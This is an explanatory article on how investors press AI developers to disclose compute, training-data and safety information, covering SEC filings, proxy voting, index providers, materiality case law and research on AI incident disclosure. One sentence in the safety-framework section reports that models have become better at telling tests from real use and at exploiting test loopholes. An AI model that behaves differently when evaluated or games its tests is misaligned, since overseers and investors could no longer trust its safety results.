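# How investors seek AI compute, training and safety data from listed companies

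## Listed companies, their owners and the ways owners obtain information

A listed company is one whose shares trade on a public exchange and which must report regularly to investors. Several AI developers (companies that train general-purpose AI models) listed in 2026, while others, such as Google's parent Alphabet, have been listed for decades. Some of their shareholders want to know how much computing power goes into training a model, what data the developer trained it on and what its safety tests found, none of which ordinary accounts contain. A shareholder cannot simply order a company to disclose this information. But shareholders, lenders and the firms that compile stock indexes can put pressure on a company that withholds it, by paying less for its securities, voting against its management or declining to hold its securities at all.

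A pension fund that owns shares in an AI developer may have purely financial reasons for wanting to know what data the company used to train its latest model. Japan Today's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* reports that Disney, Universal and other US entertainment companies are suing the Chinese developer MiniMax for copyright infringement. A MiniMax shareholder who does not know what data the company trained its models on has little basis for judging how much such a claim might cost or whether more will follow.

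### What listing means

Private companies also have shareholders. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in 2026 without listing, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). But a private company and its investors largely agree between themselves what information the investors receive, and outsiders depend on leaks. OpenAI gave its investors a revenue forecast of $105 billion for 2027, and the public learned of it from a newspaper. Once a company lists, anyone with a brokerage account can buy its shares, and the company must publish its reports to all investors at the same time.

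Companies usually become listed through an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the general public. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for its IPO to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. According to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026), the company filed a prospectus with a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November, fixed the price at $83 on 18 November and began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic sold 980 million shares and raised about $81.3 billion. It receives nothing when investors later resell those shares to each other. A low share price therefore hurts a company most when it has new shares to sell or pays its staff in shares.

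Companies disclose more financial figures when they list. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. At the time, the large US developers that were still private disclosed only limited operating figures, according to The Business Times' *China's cash-hungry tech firms rush to tap Hong Kong markets*. Zhipu's prospectus reported revenue of 191 million yuan and a net loss of 2.4 billion yuan for the first half of 2025. MiniMax reported a loss of $512 million on revenue of $53.4 million for the first three quarters, and spent $180 million on research and development. Investors could now see what building the models cost, but neither set of figures helps answer the pension fund's question about data.

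The table shows which of the main AI developers an investor could buy on an exchange in December 2026.

| AI developer | Listed company | Exchange | Trading since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Alphabet | Nasdaq | August 2004 |
| Meta | Meta | Nasdaq | May 2012 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Nasdaq | March 1986 |
| Amazon | Amazon | Nasdaq | May 1997 |
| xAI | SpaceX | Nasdaq | 12 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Nasdaq | 19 November 2026 |
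| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Zhipu | Hong Kong | 8 January 2026 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Hong Kong | 9 January 2026 |
| OpenAI | None (private) | None | Not listed |

The Hong Kong dates come from Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026). Press accounts differ on which company listed first because they use different categories. The Business Times called Zhipu and MiniMax the first large-model start-ups to go public, while The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* called Anthropic the first "frontier" AI company to trade publicly.

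It matters more to an investor whether the AI developer is the whole company or only part of one. SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI start-up, earlier in 2026, so anyone who wants a stake in xAI must also invest in rockets and the Starlink satellite business, and read accounts that cover all three. *SpaceX closes 1st trading day up 19%, market cap tops $2.1T* (Avcioglu, 2026) ranks Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon above SpaceX by market value on that day, and Meta not far below it. In companies of that size, a single model's training data can seem minor.

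OpenAI filed for an IPO in June and had planned to list in 2026. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", as Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. The company was still private in early December, when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) described a listing as possible in 2027.

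### What a US listed company files

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public registers them with the SEC, normally on Form S-1. The SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024) describes the form's two parts. Part I is the prospectus, which the company must deliver to everyone who buys or is offered the shares. It covers the business, its finances, its risks and its managers, and includes audited accounts. Part II contains further information and exhibits, which the company must file with the SEC but need not deliver to buyers. The company must also add any other information needed to keep its statements from being misleading. The prospectus is a good place for the pension fund to start, because a company selling shares has a reason to explain itself. But it describes the business at one moment, so what it says about the company's AI models can soon be out of date.

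After listing, the main document is the annual report on Form 10-K. The SEC fixes the order of topics and the company writes the text. The items listed in the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* do not include training data, so the fund has to look for indirect evidence. Item 1 describes the company's products and may mention regulation that affects them. Item 1A lists the most significant risks, though the SEC notes that companies tend not to say how they address them. Item 3 covers significant lawsuits. Item 15 calls for copies of material contracts, which could include a very large licence for books or news archives. A careful reader might learn that copyright claims could hurt the company and which suits are pending, but not what was in the dataset.

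Several checks give the fund some reason to trust what it reads. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify the report, an independent accountant audits the financial statements, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements. SEC staff must also review each company's financial statements at least once every three years, but the SEC does not vouch for a report's accuracy. These checks work best on financial information. Compute shows up in the accounts because somebody has to pay for it, whereas a developer can collect web pages at little cost and with no invoice that an auditor would look for.

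Between annual reports, companies file a shorter Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. They also announce certain important events on Form 8-K, mostly within four business days, according to the SEC. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace the three 10-Qs with one half-yearly report. Its chairman, Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, presented the change as part of a plan to encourage companies to go public and stay public. The United States has about 4,700 exchange-listed companies, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), four Wharton professors objected that the proposal overstates the benefits of the change and understates the harms. A&O Shearman (2026), in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, expects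 final rules on some of the SEC's proposals in early 2027.

Anyone following compute could lose useful detail if companies reported half-yearly. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of computing power that it had to buy at short notice and at high prices. A half-yearly report would have combined the third quarter's results with the fourth's.

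The third filing is the proxy statement, which a company sends its shareholders before a meeting. Most shareholders do not attend and instead use a form called a proxy card to authorise someone to vote for them. The statement describes each matter up for a vote and, when directors stand for election, sets out executive pay. At a typical annual meeting, shareholders elect the board, approve its choice of auditor, cast a non-binding vote on pay and decide on any proposals from shareholders, according to *Prepping for Proxy Season* by FINRA, which oversees US brokers. SEC rules determine when a company must print a shareholder's proposal in its own proxy statement, as the SEC's *Annual Meetings and Proxy Requirements* (2024) notes. This makes the document especially important to the pension fund, which could use a proposal to ask for a report on training data, and every other shareholder would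 see the request.

All of this applies to US companies. Foreign companies that trade in the United States usually file their annual reports on other forms, and Zhipu and MiniMax are subject to Hong Kong's rules.

### Who the investors are, and what they can demand

Institutional investors are pension funds, sovereign funds, insurers and asset managers that invest other people's money. They own enough shares that companies will talk to them, and they can vote, sell or ask for a meeting. They have no general right to see internal records. Even if a company is willing to share them, a US rule, Regulation FD, restricts it from passing material information privately to selected investors. An investor seeking details of a dataset that would affect the share price will normally have to either agree to keep them confidential or get the company to publish them.

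An index fund holds whatever a given stock index contains, so it cannot sell a company's shares because the company didn't answer a question. It cannot easily refuse to buy shares either. When SpaceX listed, funds following MSCI's indexes had to buy its shares within 10 trading days, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). The analytics firm Intropic, cited by The Korea Times, estimated that index-tracking funds would buy up to 30 percent of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of 2026. Index fund managers can still vote and talk privately with companies, but they have few other options.

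Index providers, such as MSCI and S&P Dow Jones Indices, decide which companies belong to an index, and therefore what the funds that track it buy. A provider has no vote and no right to inspect anything, but it sets the conditions of entry and could in principle require some form of disclosure. Listed companies do not join an index automatically. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX belonged to the S&P 500 on the day Anthropic began trading, according to Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*, although each was worth well over a trillion dollars.

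Proxy advisers such as Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis recommend how shareholders should vote. Large asset managers buy their research because they vote at thousands of meetings a year and cannot study every proposal. An adviser can recommend that clients support a request for a developer to describe its training data, but it cannot force the developer to comply, and clients are free to ignore the recommendation.

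Lenders can write their demands for information into a contract. A bank can refuse to lend until it has seen certain documents, and can require the borrower to keep supplying them for the life of the loan. Buyers of publicly traded bonds have less room to negotiate and rely more on published reports and credit ratings. AI developers are moving towards debt markets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he hopes for an investment-grade rating and would like to use debt at some point. OpenAI plans to borrow but does not yet have a rating from the main agencies, and Exame notes that this may raise its borrowing costs. Lenders care about repayment, so they would ask about training data if a copyright judgment threatened the loan, but they would have little reason to share the answer with anyone else.

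### Pricing, voting and exclusion

Investors exert pricing pressure when they pay less for a company's shares, or charge it more interest, because they cannot judge a risk. The pension fund might assume the worst about an undisclosed dataset and bid less for the shares. This pressure matters most when the company needs money, as MiniMax did in July 2026, when it sought HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) from new shares and convertible bonds while its share price was falling. Hsiao (2026), in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*, linked fresh selling to the end of a lock-up, a period in which early holders may not sell, so the case is not evidence that investors penalized secrecy. It does show a developer returning to investors only six months after listing and depending on the price they would then pay. One doubtful investor has little effect on the price. The research firm Morningstar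 valued SpaceX at $780 billion before its IPO, but buyers paid a price that implied a value of about $1.77 trillion.

Shareholders can vote to elect or oppose directors and to support or reject proposals. A proposal asking for a report on training data is usually non-binding, so the board may decline it even if a majority supports it. Voting power is not always proportional to ownership. Musk holds roughly 85 percent of the voting power at SpaceX, according to KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026), so if he opposed a proposal for such a report on xAI's models, it would receive about 15 percent support even if every other shareholder voted for it. Some shares carry no vote, including the $26 billion of Anthropic shares that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and four other technology companies bought.

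Exclusion is a decision not to hold a company, or to leave it out of an index, because of its conduct or governance. A pension fund that excludes a developer changes only its own holdings, whereas an index provider that does so changes the holdings of every fund tracking the index. A company that is missing from an index because it listed recently has not been excluded in this sense.

Before any of these, investors often try engagement, which means privately asking a company to change or disclose something. The pension fund might ask the developer's managers whether they keep a record of their data sources and whether they would publish a summary. The managers can refuse, so the fund's leverage comes from what it could do next. Outsiders rarely find out what the two sides discussed.

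Lawsuits and regulation can force companies to disclose information. In a copyright case, a US court can order a developer to show the other side what it trained on, often under terms that keep the material from the public. Shareholders can also sue, typically after losses they blame on a misleading statement. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the content they used for training, whether they are listed, like Alphabet, or privately held, like OpenAI.

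## What investors ask AI developers to disclose

If an investor asks an AI developer to be "more transparent about AI", the company can choose what to reveal, and a page of principles is the easiest thing to publish. A request for specific data is harder to avoid answering. The data fall into three kinds: compute, training data and safety data.

### Definitions and borderline cases

Compute data describe the computing power that a developer has used, controls or has agreed to buy. They include training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. They also include the chips a developer owns or rents, the power its data centres can draw, its commitments to buy more capacity, how it splits computing between training models and serving them to customers, and the energy and water it consumes.

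This list leaves out capital spending, which listed companies report every quarter and investors often use as a stand-in for AI compute. Alphabet's capital spending pays for land and buildings as well as chips, and many of those chips run Search and YouTube or serve cloud customers. Computing that a developer rents by the hour is an operating cost, so it does not appear in capital spending. Prices also vary. Anthropic paid above-normal prices for $5 billion of hurried purchases in the third quarter of 2026, so converting that sum into chips at normal prices would overestimate what it got.

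Investors ask developers where their training data came from, what they licensed, whether the data includes personal data, and how they treat people who opt out of having their material used. Developers often describe their sources as "publicly available information". This doesn't show whether they had permission to use the material, because material that anyone can read online may still be subject to copyright or privacy law (MSCI, 2024).

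Safety data are the results of tests for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, records of incidents, the safeguards a developer applies, and its reasons for releasing, restricting or delaying a model. A single release can involve several of these. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how multiple developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

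A company can warn of AI risks in its annual report without disclosing any safety data. It can truthfully write that its models may produce harmful output whether or not it has tested them. Fowler (2026) writes in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* that "AI disclosure" among S&P 500 companies rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, but these figures count companies that reported at least one material AI risk.

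### What investors have put in writing

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, has published some of the most detailed expectations. In a 2023 statement, its chief executive, Tangen, and its chief governance and compliance officer, Smith Ihenacho, wrote that companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their AI systems. They also want companies to evaluate a system's limitations and the consequences if it fails, with independent verification and regular audits.

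The fund asks companies to give information to "relevant and trusted third parties, such as auditors or regulators", so a developer could meet much of the request without telling shareholders what was in a dataset. This may be a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but shareholders would then have to rely on the auditor's conclusions.

*AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief by the US shareholder advocacy group Majority Action, reproduces the expectations of four other investors. The asset management arm of the British insurer Legal & General wants each company to name a board member or committee responsible for AI, and to disclose its governance policies and risk processes regularly. It also asks companies to identify high-risk systems and describe what they are doing about them. It wants systems to be "explainable", meaning that the company's own board and managers should be able to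 describe a system's inputs, processes and outputs.

Railpen, which invests the pensions of British railway workers, also considers harm to people outside the company, including discrimination, misinformation and job losses. It will consider supporting shareholder proposals on AI reporting, and voting against the responsible director if it finds both "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance.

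The San Francisco and Vermont public pension funds ask companies to disclose the board's role in overseeing AI and how directors keep up with the technology. San Francisco's fund will generally not base its votes on a company's AI oversight or disclosure unless there has been a material incident. It may oppose directors if there is evidence that poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders, and Vermont's policy is similar. A developer that published nothing about its training data would therefore be unlikely to lose either fund's vote over it until shareholders had been harmed.

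The largest joint effort is an investor coalition on ethical AI convened by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that assesses companies' social performance. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management in November 2025. It asks technology companies to adopt and publicly disclose:

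1. ethical principles for developing, deploying or buying AI
2. strong governance and oversight of AI across the value chain
3. the specific tools and programmes that put the principles into practice, including for individual products
4. processes for assessing AI's impact, especially on human rights in high-risk uses

A company could meet the first two requests without revealing anything about a particular model. Investors could learn more from impact assessments if the company publishes the results as well as the process.

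In these documents, neither the coalition nor the five investors ask for training compute or chip counts. Railpen mentions power use, but only as a source of emissions. One likely reason is that these investors wrote their expectations for every company that uses AI, including banks and retailers that will never train a large model. There is some wider demand for information about spending. In a 2025 PwC survey, cited in Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), 42 percent of investors wanted more transparency about companies' AI investments.

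Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentions AI in its proxy voting policy. A developer therefore cannot look up in these policies what level of AI disclosure the investors expect, or what would lead them to withdraw their support.

Some investors that engage on AI focus mainly on companies other than AI developers. The asset manager Federated Hermes concentrates on small and medium-sized companies, where it has better access to management, and particularly on those that build applications on top of AI models. In 2025, California's teachers' pension fund spoke to 18 companies in sectors such as retail, restaurants and healthcare about AI's effects on their workers.

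### What the large listed developers publish

The table lists each item, why an investor might want it, who asks for it and what large listed developers typically published in 2025 and 2026.

| Item | Question it helps an investor answer | Who asks | What developers publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | What did this model take to build, and what might the next one cost? | Academic researchers | Rarely a figure for a leading model |
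| Chips owned or rented | How much equipment will need replacing, and when? | Equity analysts | Spending, and occasional chip counts |
| Power capacity | Can the company run the chips it has bought? | Equity analysts | Occasional totals, with no common measure |
| Purchase commitments | What must the company pay even if demand falls? | Lenders and credit analysts | Total value, in notes to the accounts |
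| Split between training and serving | How much spending supports current sales? | Equity analysts | Usually nothing |
| Energy and water use | Could shortages or local opposition stop a project? | Investors with environmental mandates | Totals or ratios, and some figures by site |
| Data sources | Who might sue? | Norges Bank, in general terms | Broad categories |
| Data licences | What will it cost to keep using the material? | Mainly rights holders | Some deals, seldom the terms |
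| Personal data | Could a privacy regulator intervene? | Some filers of shareholder proposals | General statements about user data |
| Opt-outs | Will the same data be available for the next model? | Mainly rights holders | Instructions, but not how many people opt out |
| Safety test results | Could the model cause serious harm? | Norges Bank | Selected results, published with a model |
| Incidents | Has harm occurred, and is the company liable? | No explicit request, though San Francisco may act on them | Individual cases, with no regular count |
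| Safeguards | What has the company done about known dangers? | Norges Bank, Legal & General | Descriptions in safety policies |
| Release decisions | Would the company delay revenue for the sake of safety? | No explicit request | Procedures, and reasons in some cases |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual academic assessment, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most opaque about training data and training compute. Stanford University (2025), where some of the researchers work, also lists environmental impact among the main gaps. The researchers conclude that transparency has deteriorated. But they added new indicators in 2025 and assessed companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time, so the fall is not due only to changes in companies' behaviour.

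More than a dozen investors pressed the large technology companies on water use before the annual meetings of spring 2026, according to Reuters' *Investors press Amazon, Microsoft and Google on water, power use* (2026). They had a financial reason to ask, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google had each recently abandoned multibillion-dollar data centres over local opposition. They wanted figures for each site, since a company-wide total cannot show which projects are at risk. One of the investors, Trillium Asset Management, had also filed a proposal asking Alphabet how it would meet its climate goals. Alphabet pledged in 2020 to halve its emissions by 2030, but Trillium says they have risen by 51 percent.

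The companies' 2025 reports were difficult to compare. Meta gave water use for sites it owned but not for those it leased. Google included leased sites but left out those run by third parties. Microsoft gave a total without a breakdown by site. Amazon gave only water use per unit of power, which can fall even as total water use rises. Reuters first reported that Amazon had also published a total, but corrected this in *Investors press Amazon, Microsoft and Google on water, power use*, carried by Zawya.

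Microsoft has since published water and power figures for individual data centres, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, told Axios this was a significant improvement. Before Meta's 2026 report came out, he ranked the company first for transparency, with Google and Microsoft roughly tied for second. Amazon came last because it disclosed the fewest measures and gave no figure for its electricity use, although it reported the best water efficiency.

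The scope of a company's disclosure can matter more than its precision. Only Meta discloses the water used to generate its electricity, which de Vries-Gao calculated was about 24 times the amount used at its data centres. Peter Gleick of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, doubts that it is fair to hold technology companies responsible for that water, though he considers the question legitimate. Even with complete figures for a site, an investor could not tell how much of the electricity or water went into training a model.

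In October 2024, MSCI checked seven leading developers and found that five had given some indication of what training data they used. All five relied on some combination of publicly available information, licensed material and user data. Eastman (2025), in *Attention, GenAI models*, lists the seven as Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of them were private at the time. MSCI did not identify the two that disclosed nothing, so readers cannot tell from its check whether listed developers were more open than private ones.

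The categories are too broad to help much with the pension fund's question about copyright claims. An investor trying to estimate a legal bill needs to know whose work the developer used and on what terms. Opt-outs raise a separate concern about future supply. MSCI cites Data Provenance Initiative research that found the availability of high-quality data fell by 25 percent between 2023 and 2024 as website owners blocked the programs that collect it. A developer may be unable to use the same sources for its next model, or may have to start paying for them.

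Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier AI safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Investors still need test results to see whether the developer followed its plan. But models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a reassuring result may mean little unless the developer also explains how it ran the test.

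### Principles and practice

Many companies have responded to investors by publishing ethical principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance tracks 200 technology companies and found that 71 had published principles by September 2024, up from 52 a year earlier. Of the 44 companies that the investor coalition first approached in 2022, 19 published their first principles within about a year and a half. Some told the coalition privately that its pressure had prompted or sped up the decision. But the alliance was judging the success of a coalition it had convened itself, and generative AI became a major public issue during the same period, so some of the 19 would probably have published principles anyway.

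Progress has since slowed. The World Benchmarking Alliance later counted nine companies that published principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024.

Principles are also a weak guide to what a company does. The German software company SAP offers slightly better evidence. It requires an ethics assessment for every AI project and has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years. That number shows that people use the process, but to judge how strict it is, an investor would also need to know how many projects SAP rejected or changed.

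The largest survey of corporate practice comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, whose AI Company Data Initiative covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Its researchers used a language model to search public documents for explicit evidence of each practice, checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and invited companies to correct or add to the results. They found that:

- 43.7 percent of companies had published an AI strategy or guidelines
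- 40 percent reported oversight of AI by the board or a committee
- 12.4 percent reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems
- 2.7 percent reported a formal register of their AI models

Of the companies with an AI strategy, 24 percent, or about a tenth of the whole sample, reported a policy for evaluating the quality of training data. The initiative gives two figures for the share of all companies that follow a formal AI governance framework, 13 percent and 28.7 percent. The lower figure is consistent with its finding that only about 27 percent of the companies with a strategy cite a framework.

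These numbers measure what companies have published. A company that keeps an excellent internal register but never mentions it would count among the 97.3 percent without one. Most of the companies also use AI rather than develop it, so the averages are a poor guide to Alphabet or Meta. The survey is more useful for showing that companies are far more likely to report a strategy or a committee than a control that someone could check.

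An earlier sample of 1,000 companies from the same initiative shows a similar gap inside companies. Fowler reports that 71 percent of those with an AI strategy included ethical principles in it, but only 41 percent made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them. MSCI looked at the 50 largest consumer-facing companies in October 2024 and found no evidence of a responsible AI policy at 48 percent of them. Only Adobe explicitly committed to respecting copyright and avoiding publicly available online data, which it could do because it already had a library of licensed images and other content.

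### Why companies withhold information

Some companies do not reply to investors. Since 2022, 52 of the 76 companies the coalition approached have responded in some way, and 31 have agreed to a virtual meeting. The World Benchmarking Alliance reports that Microsoft was the only one of the five largest technology companies actively talking to the coalition in late 2025. The other four, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta, had a poor record of engagement.

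Companies that explain why they withhold information often cite competition. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's training compute, hardware or dataset construction, citing both competition and safety. Competition is a reasonable argument for withholding the exact mix of data in a new model, which a rival could copy. It is a weaker argument for withholding electricity use, because Google, Meta and Microsoft compete with one another and still publish more about it than Amazon does. Boris Gamazaychikov, an adviser on AI's environmental impact, told Axios that being publicly traded adds to companies' reluctance to disclose. If he is right, listing may make a developer more cautious about voluntary disclosure.

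Security is a better reason for withholding some safety data. Details of how a safeguard detects dangerous requests could help someone evade it, and test results may reveal weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. A developer could still publish a summary, delay publication until it has fixed the problem, or let an outside auditor examine the details, as Norges Bank suggests. Security is not a reason for a company to withhold whether it tested a model at all.

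Companies also object to the measures themselves. Google does not publish a company-wide water efficiency figure, arguing that a global average would hide its efforts to manage risks locally. De Vries-Gao estimates from Google's own data that Google would rank last on that measure, which gives it another reason not to publish. Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, has called for a single reporting standard, which does not yet exist. Some companies outside the core technology industry told the coalition that AI risks were less material to them and that standards were still at an early stage. Some in the chip supply chain argued that the AI systems people eventually use were not a core part of their business.

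Litigation gives a company a reason not to disclose its training data, even if the company doesn't say so. A list of the books and films used to train a model would help copyright owners decide whether to sue. It would also help investors estimate the company's liability, but publishing it could increase that liability. Existing shareholders might therefore prefer that the company keep the list private, even though prospective buyers of the shares would want to see it.

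The company may also not have the information. Eastman, MSCI's head of sustainable finance research, told Savage (*Invisible AI data trails a clear ESG risk*, 2025) that companies that are not open about their data may be doing something "a little dodgy" or may not know what they have. She added that boards may not have the expertise to ask the right questions. A pension fund that asks whether the developer keeps a record of its data sources could also ask who on the board has seen it. The developer can answer both questions without revealing what is in the dataset.

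## Material information and disclosure standards

A developer that records its data sources may still be free to keep that record private. For a US listed company, that depends largely on whether the information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding how to invest or vote.

### How US courts define materiality

The definition of a material fact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute over a takeover. National Industries owned 34 percent of TSC Industries and offered the other shareholders its own securities in exchange for their shares. The two companies sent out a joint proxy statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's control of TSC and about the value of the offer. An appeals court sided with Northway, reasoning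 that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

For a fact to be material, the Supreme Court required "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important", because it thought "might" was too weak a standard. Shareholders who sue need not prove that the missing fact would have changed anyone's vote, only that it would probably have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The justices worried that under a looser test, companies afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

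The proxy statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did say that National owned 34 percent of TSC and had nominated five of its ten directors. The Court therefore refused to treat the omission as plainly material and sent the case back. The same reasoning would apply to a developer whose annual report already warns that authors are suing it over pirated books. Disclosing the number of books could add a great deal to the total mix of information, even though naming one more title would add little.

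Many AI risks concern events that may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court considered when uncertain events are material in *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al.* (1988). Shareholders who had sold their stock before Basic announced a merger sued the company for having publicly denied that it was in talks. The Court held that the materiality of such talks depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* describes this as multiplying probability by magnitude, but the Court wrote of balancing the two, which leaves more room for judgement.

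A company must disclose a material fact only when an SEC rule requires it or when omitting it would make something else the company said misleading. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, in a case against Macquarie Infrastructure, that silence alone does not breach the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. A developer may therefore be within the law if it says nothing about its training data, but it risks liability if it falsely claims to use only licensed material.

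### A small chance of losing everything

Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and has a 0.1 percent chance of losing all that value within a year, perhaps because someone uses its model to cause a disaster and governments shut the company down. The expected loss is 0.1 percent of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion.

That is a lot of money, but only 0.1 percent of the company's value, or about 8 cents on an $83 share. Technology shares often move ten times as much in a day. A company of this size also faces many other remote disasters, such as a war that cuts off its chip supply. If it had to describe them all, shareholders would get the avalanche of information that the Supreme Court warned about.

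Multiplying the size of a loss by its probability treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin as equivalent to a certain loss of $1.5 billion, but someone with all their savings in the company would consider the chance of ruin worse. A pension fund with hundreds of holdings has less reason to care about the difference, unless the same disaster would also damage its other investments.

The more serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the 0.1 percent probability. Investors already know in a general way that AI could cause a disaster, so repeating this would hardly alter the total mix of information, but a fact that changed their estimate of the probability could. If unpublished test results would lead a reasonable investor to raise the probability from 0.1 to 2 percent, the expected loss would increase by (0.02 − 0.001) × $1.5 trillion, or $28.5 billion, which is 1.9 percent of the company's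 value. The test results might therefore be material, even though the general risk probably isn't on its own.

Neither court case sets a percentage above which a loss becomes material. Accountants often start from 5 percent when judging errors in financial statements, though SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on that figure alone.

The calculation also leaves out any damage beyond the value of the company. If the disaster caused $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm to the world would be $10 billion, but shareholders' expected loss would still be $1.5 billion because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth.

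### Whether harm to others comes back to the company

Under financial materiality, the approach behind US securities law, companies disclose only what matters to investors. Under impact materiality, they disclose harm to other people, even if it never costs the company anything. Double materiality requires both. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes the main argument for keeping to the financial approach: harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue, so a company that reports its financial risks properly will end up reporting the harm too.

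For that to work, somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the developer. The victims must have a legal claim, an authority must act for them, or customers must be willing to leave. The cost must then be large enough to matter to a very large company. These conditions were met when authors discovered that Anthropic had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. US copyright law sets damages per work, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

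Other harms may never cost the company anything. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded in three public databases between January 2016 and September 2026, along with 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 risk types. For 1,901 incidents, they had suitable filings from before and after the event and could check whether the company had warned investors about that type of risk.

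| Did the company's filings disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5 percent |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2 percent |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4 percent |
| Never | 950 | 50.0 percent |

The companies disclosed the risk type for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings had already covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or afterwards.

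Discrimination and privacy incidents fell in between, with 55 to 64 percent undisclosed. This is roughly what one would expect if companies tend to disclose the risks that could cost them money, because the victims of a privacy breach can complain or sue, whereas no individual has much of a claim over damage to public debate. Fraud also fits this pattern, as companies had not disclosed the risk type for 42 percent of fraud incidents. Scammers who run deepfake advertisements on Facebook harm the people they cheat, but US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

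Company size also matters, because an injury that would be serious for a small company may be immaterial to one worth trillions. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72.

The overall figure of 50 percent is hard to interpret for two reasons. Nearly half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI, so the extent of useful disclosure is probably lower. Disclosure also improved over time, with the undisclosed share falling from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, though it stayed close to 100 percent for harms to society.

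The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not how much the incidents cost them. Some companies may have suffered material losses and failed to report the risk. Allmendinger and colleagues think it more likely that the harms cost the companies little, and they suggest that regulators could make such harms material by imposing fines. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. But an authority has to detect the harm and bring a case, so fines would make these harms material only where regulators are active.

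A pension fund has another reason to doubt the argument. It owns shares in many companies, so a harm that costs the developer nothing may still reduce the value of the fund's other holdings. A developer's SEC filings cover risks to the developer, so they would leave out that loss too.

### What the SEC's rules cover

Two parts of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what filings must contain, matter most for AI. Item 105, the rule behind the risk factors in the annual report, requires companies to describe the material factors that make an investment in them risky. It discourages generic warnings but does not require companies to give probabilities or test results.

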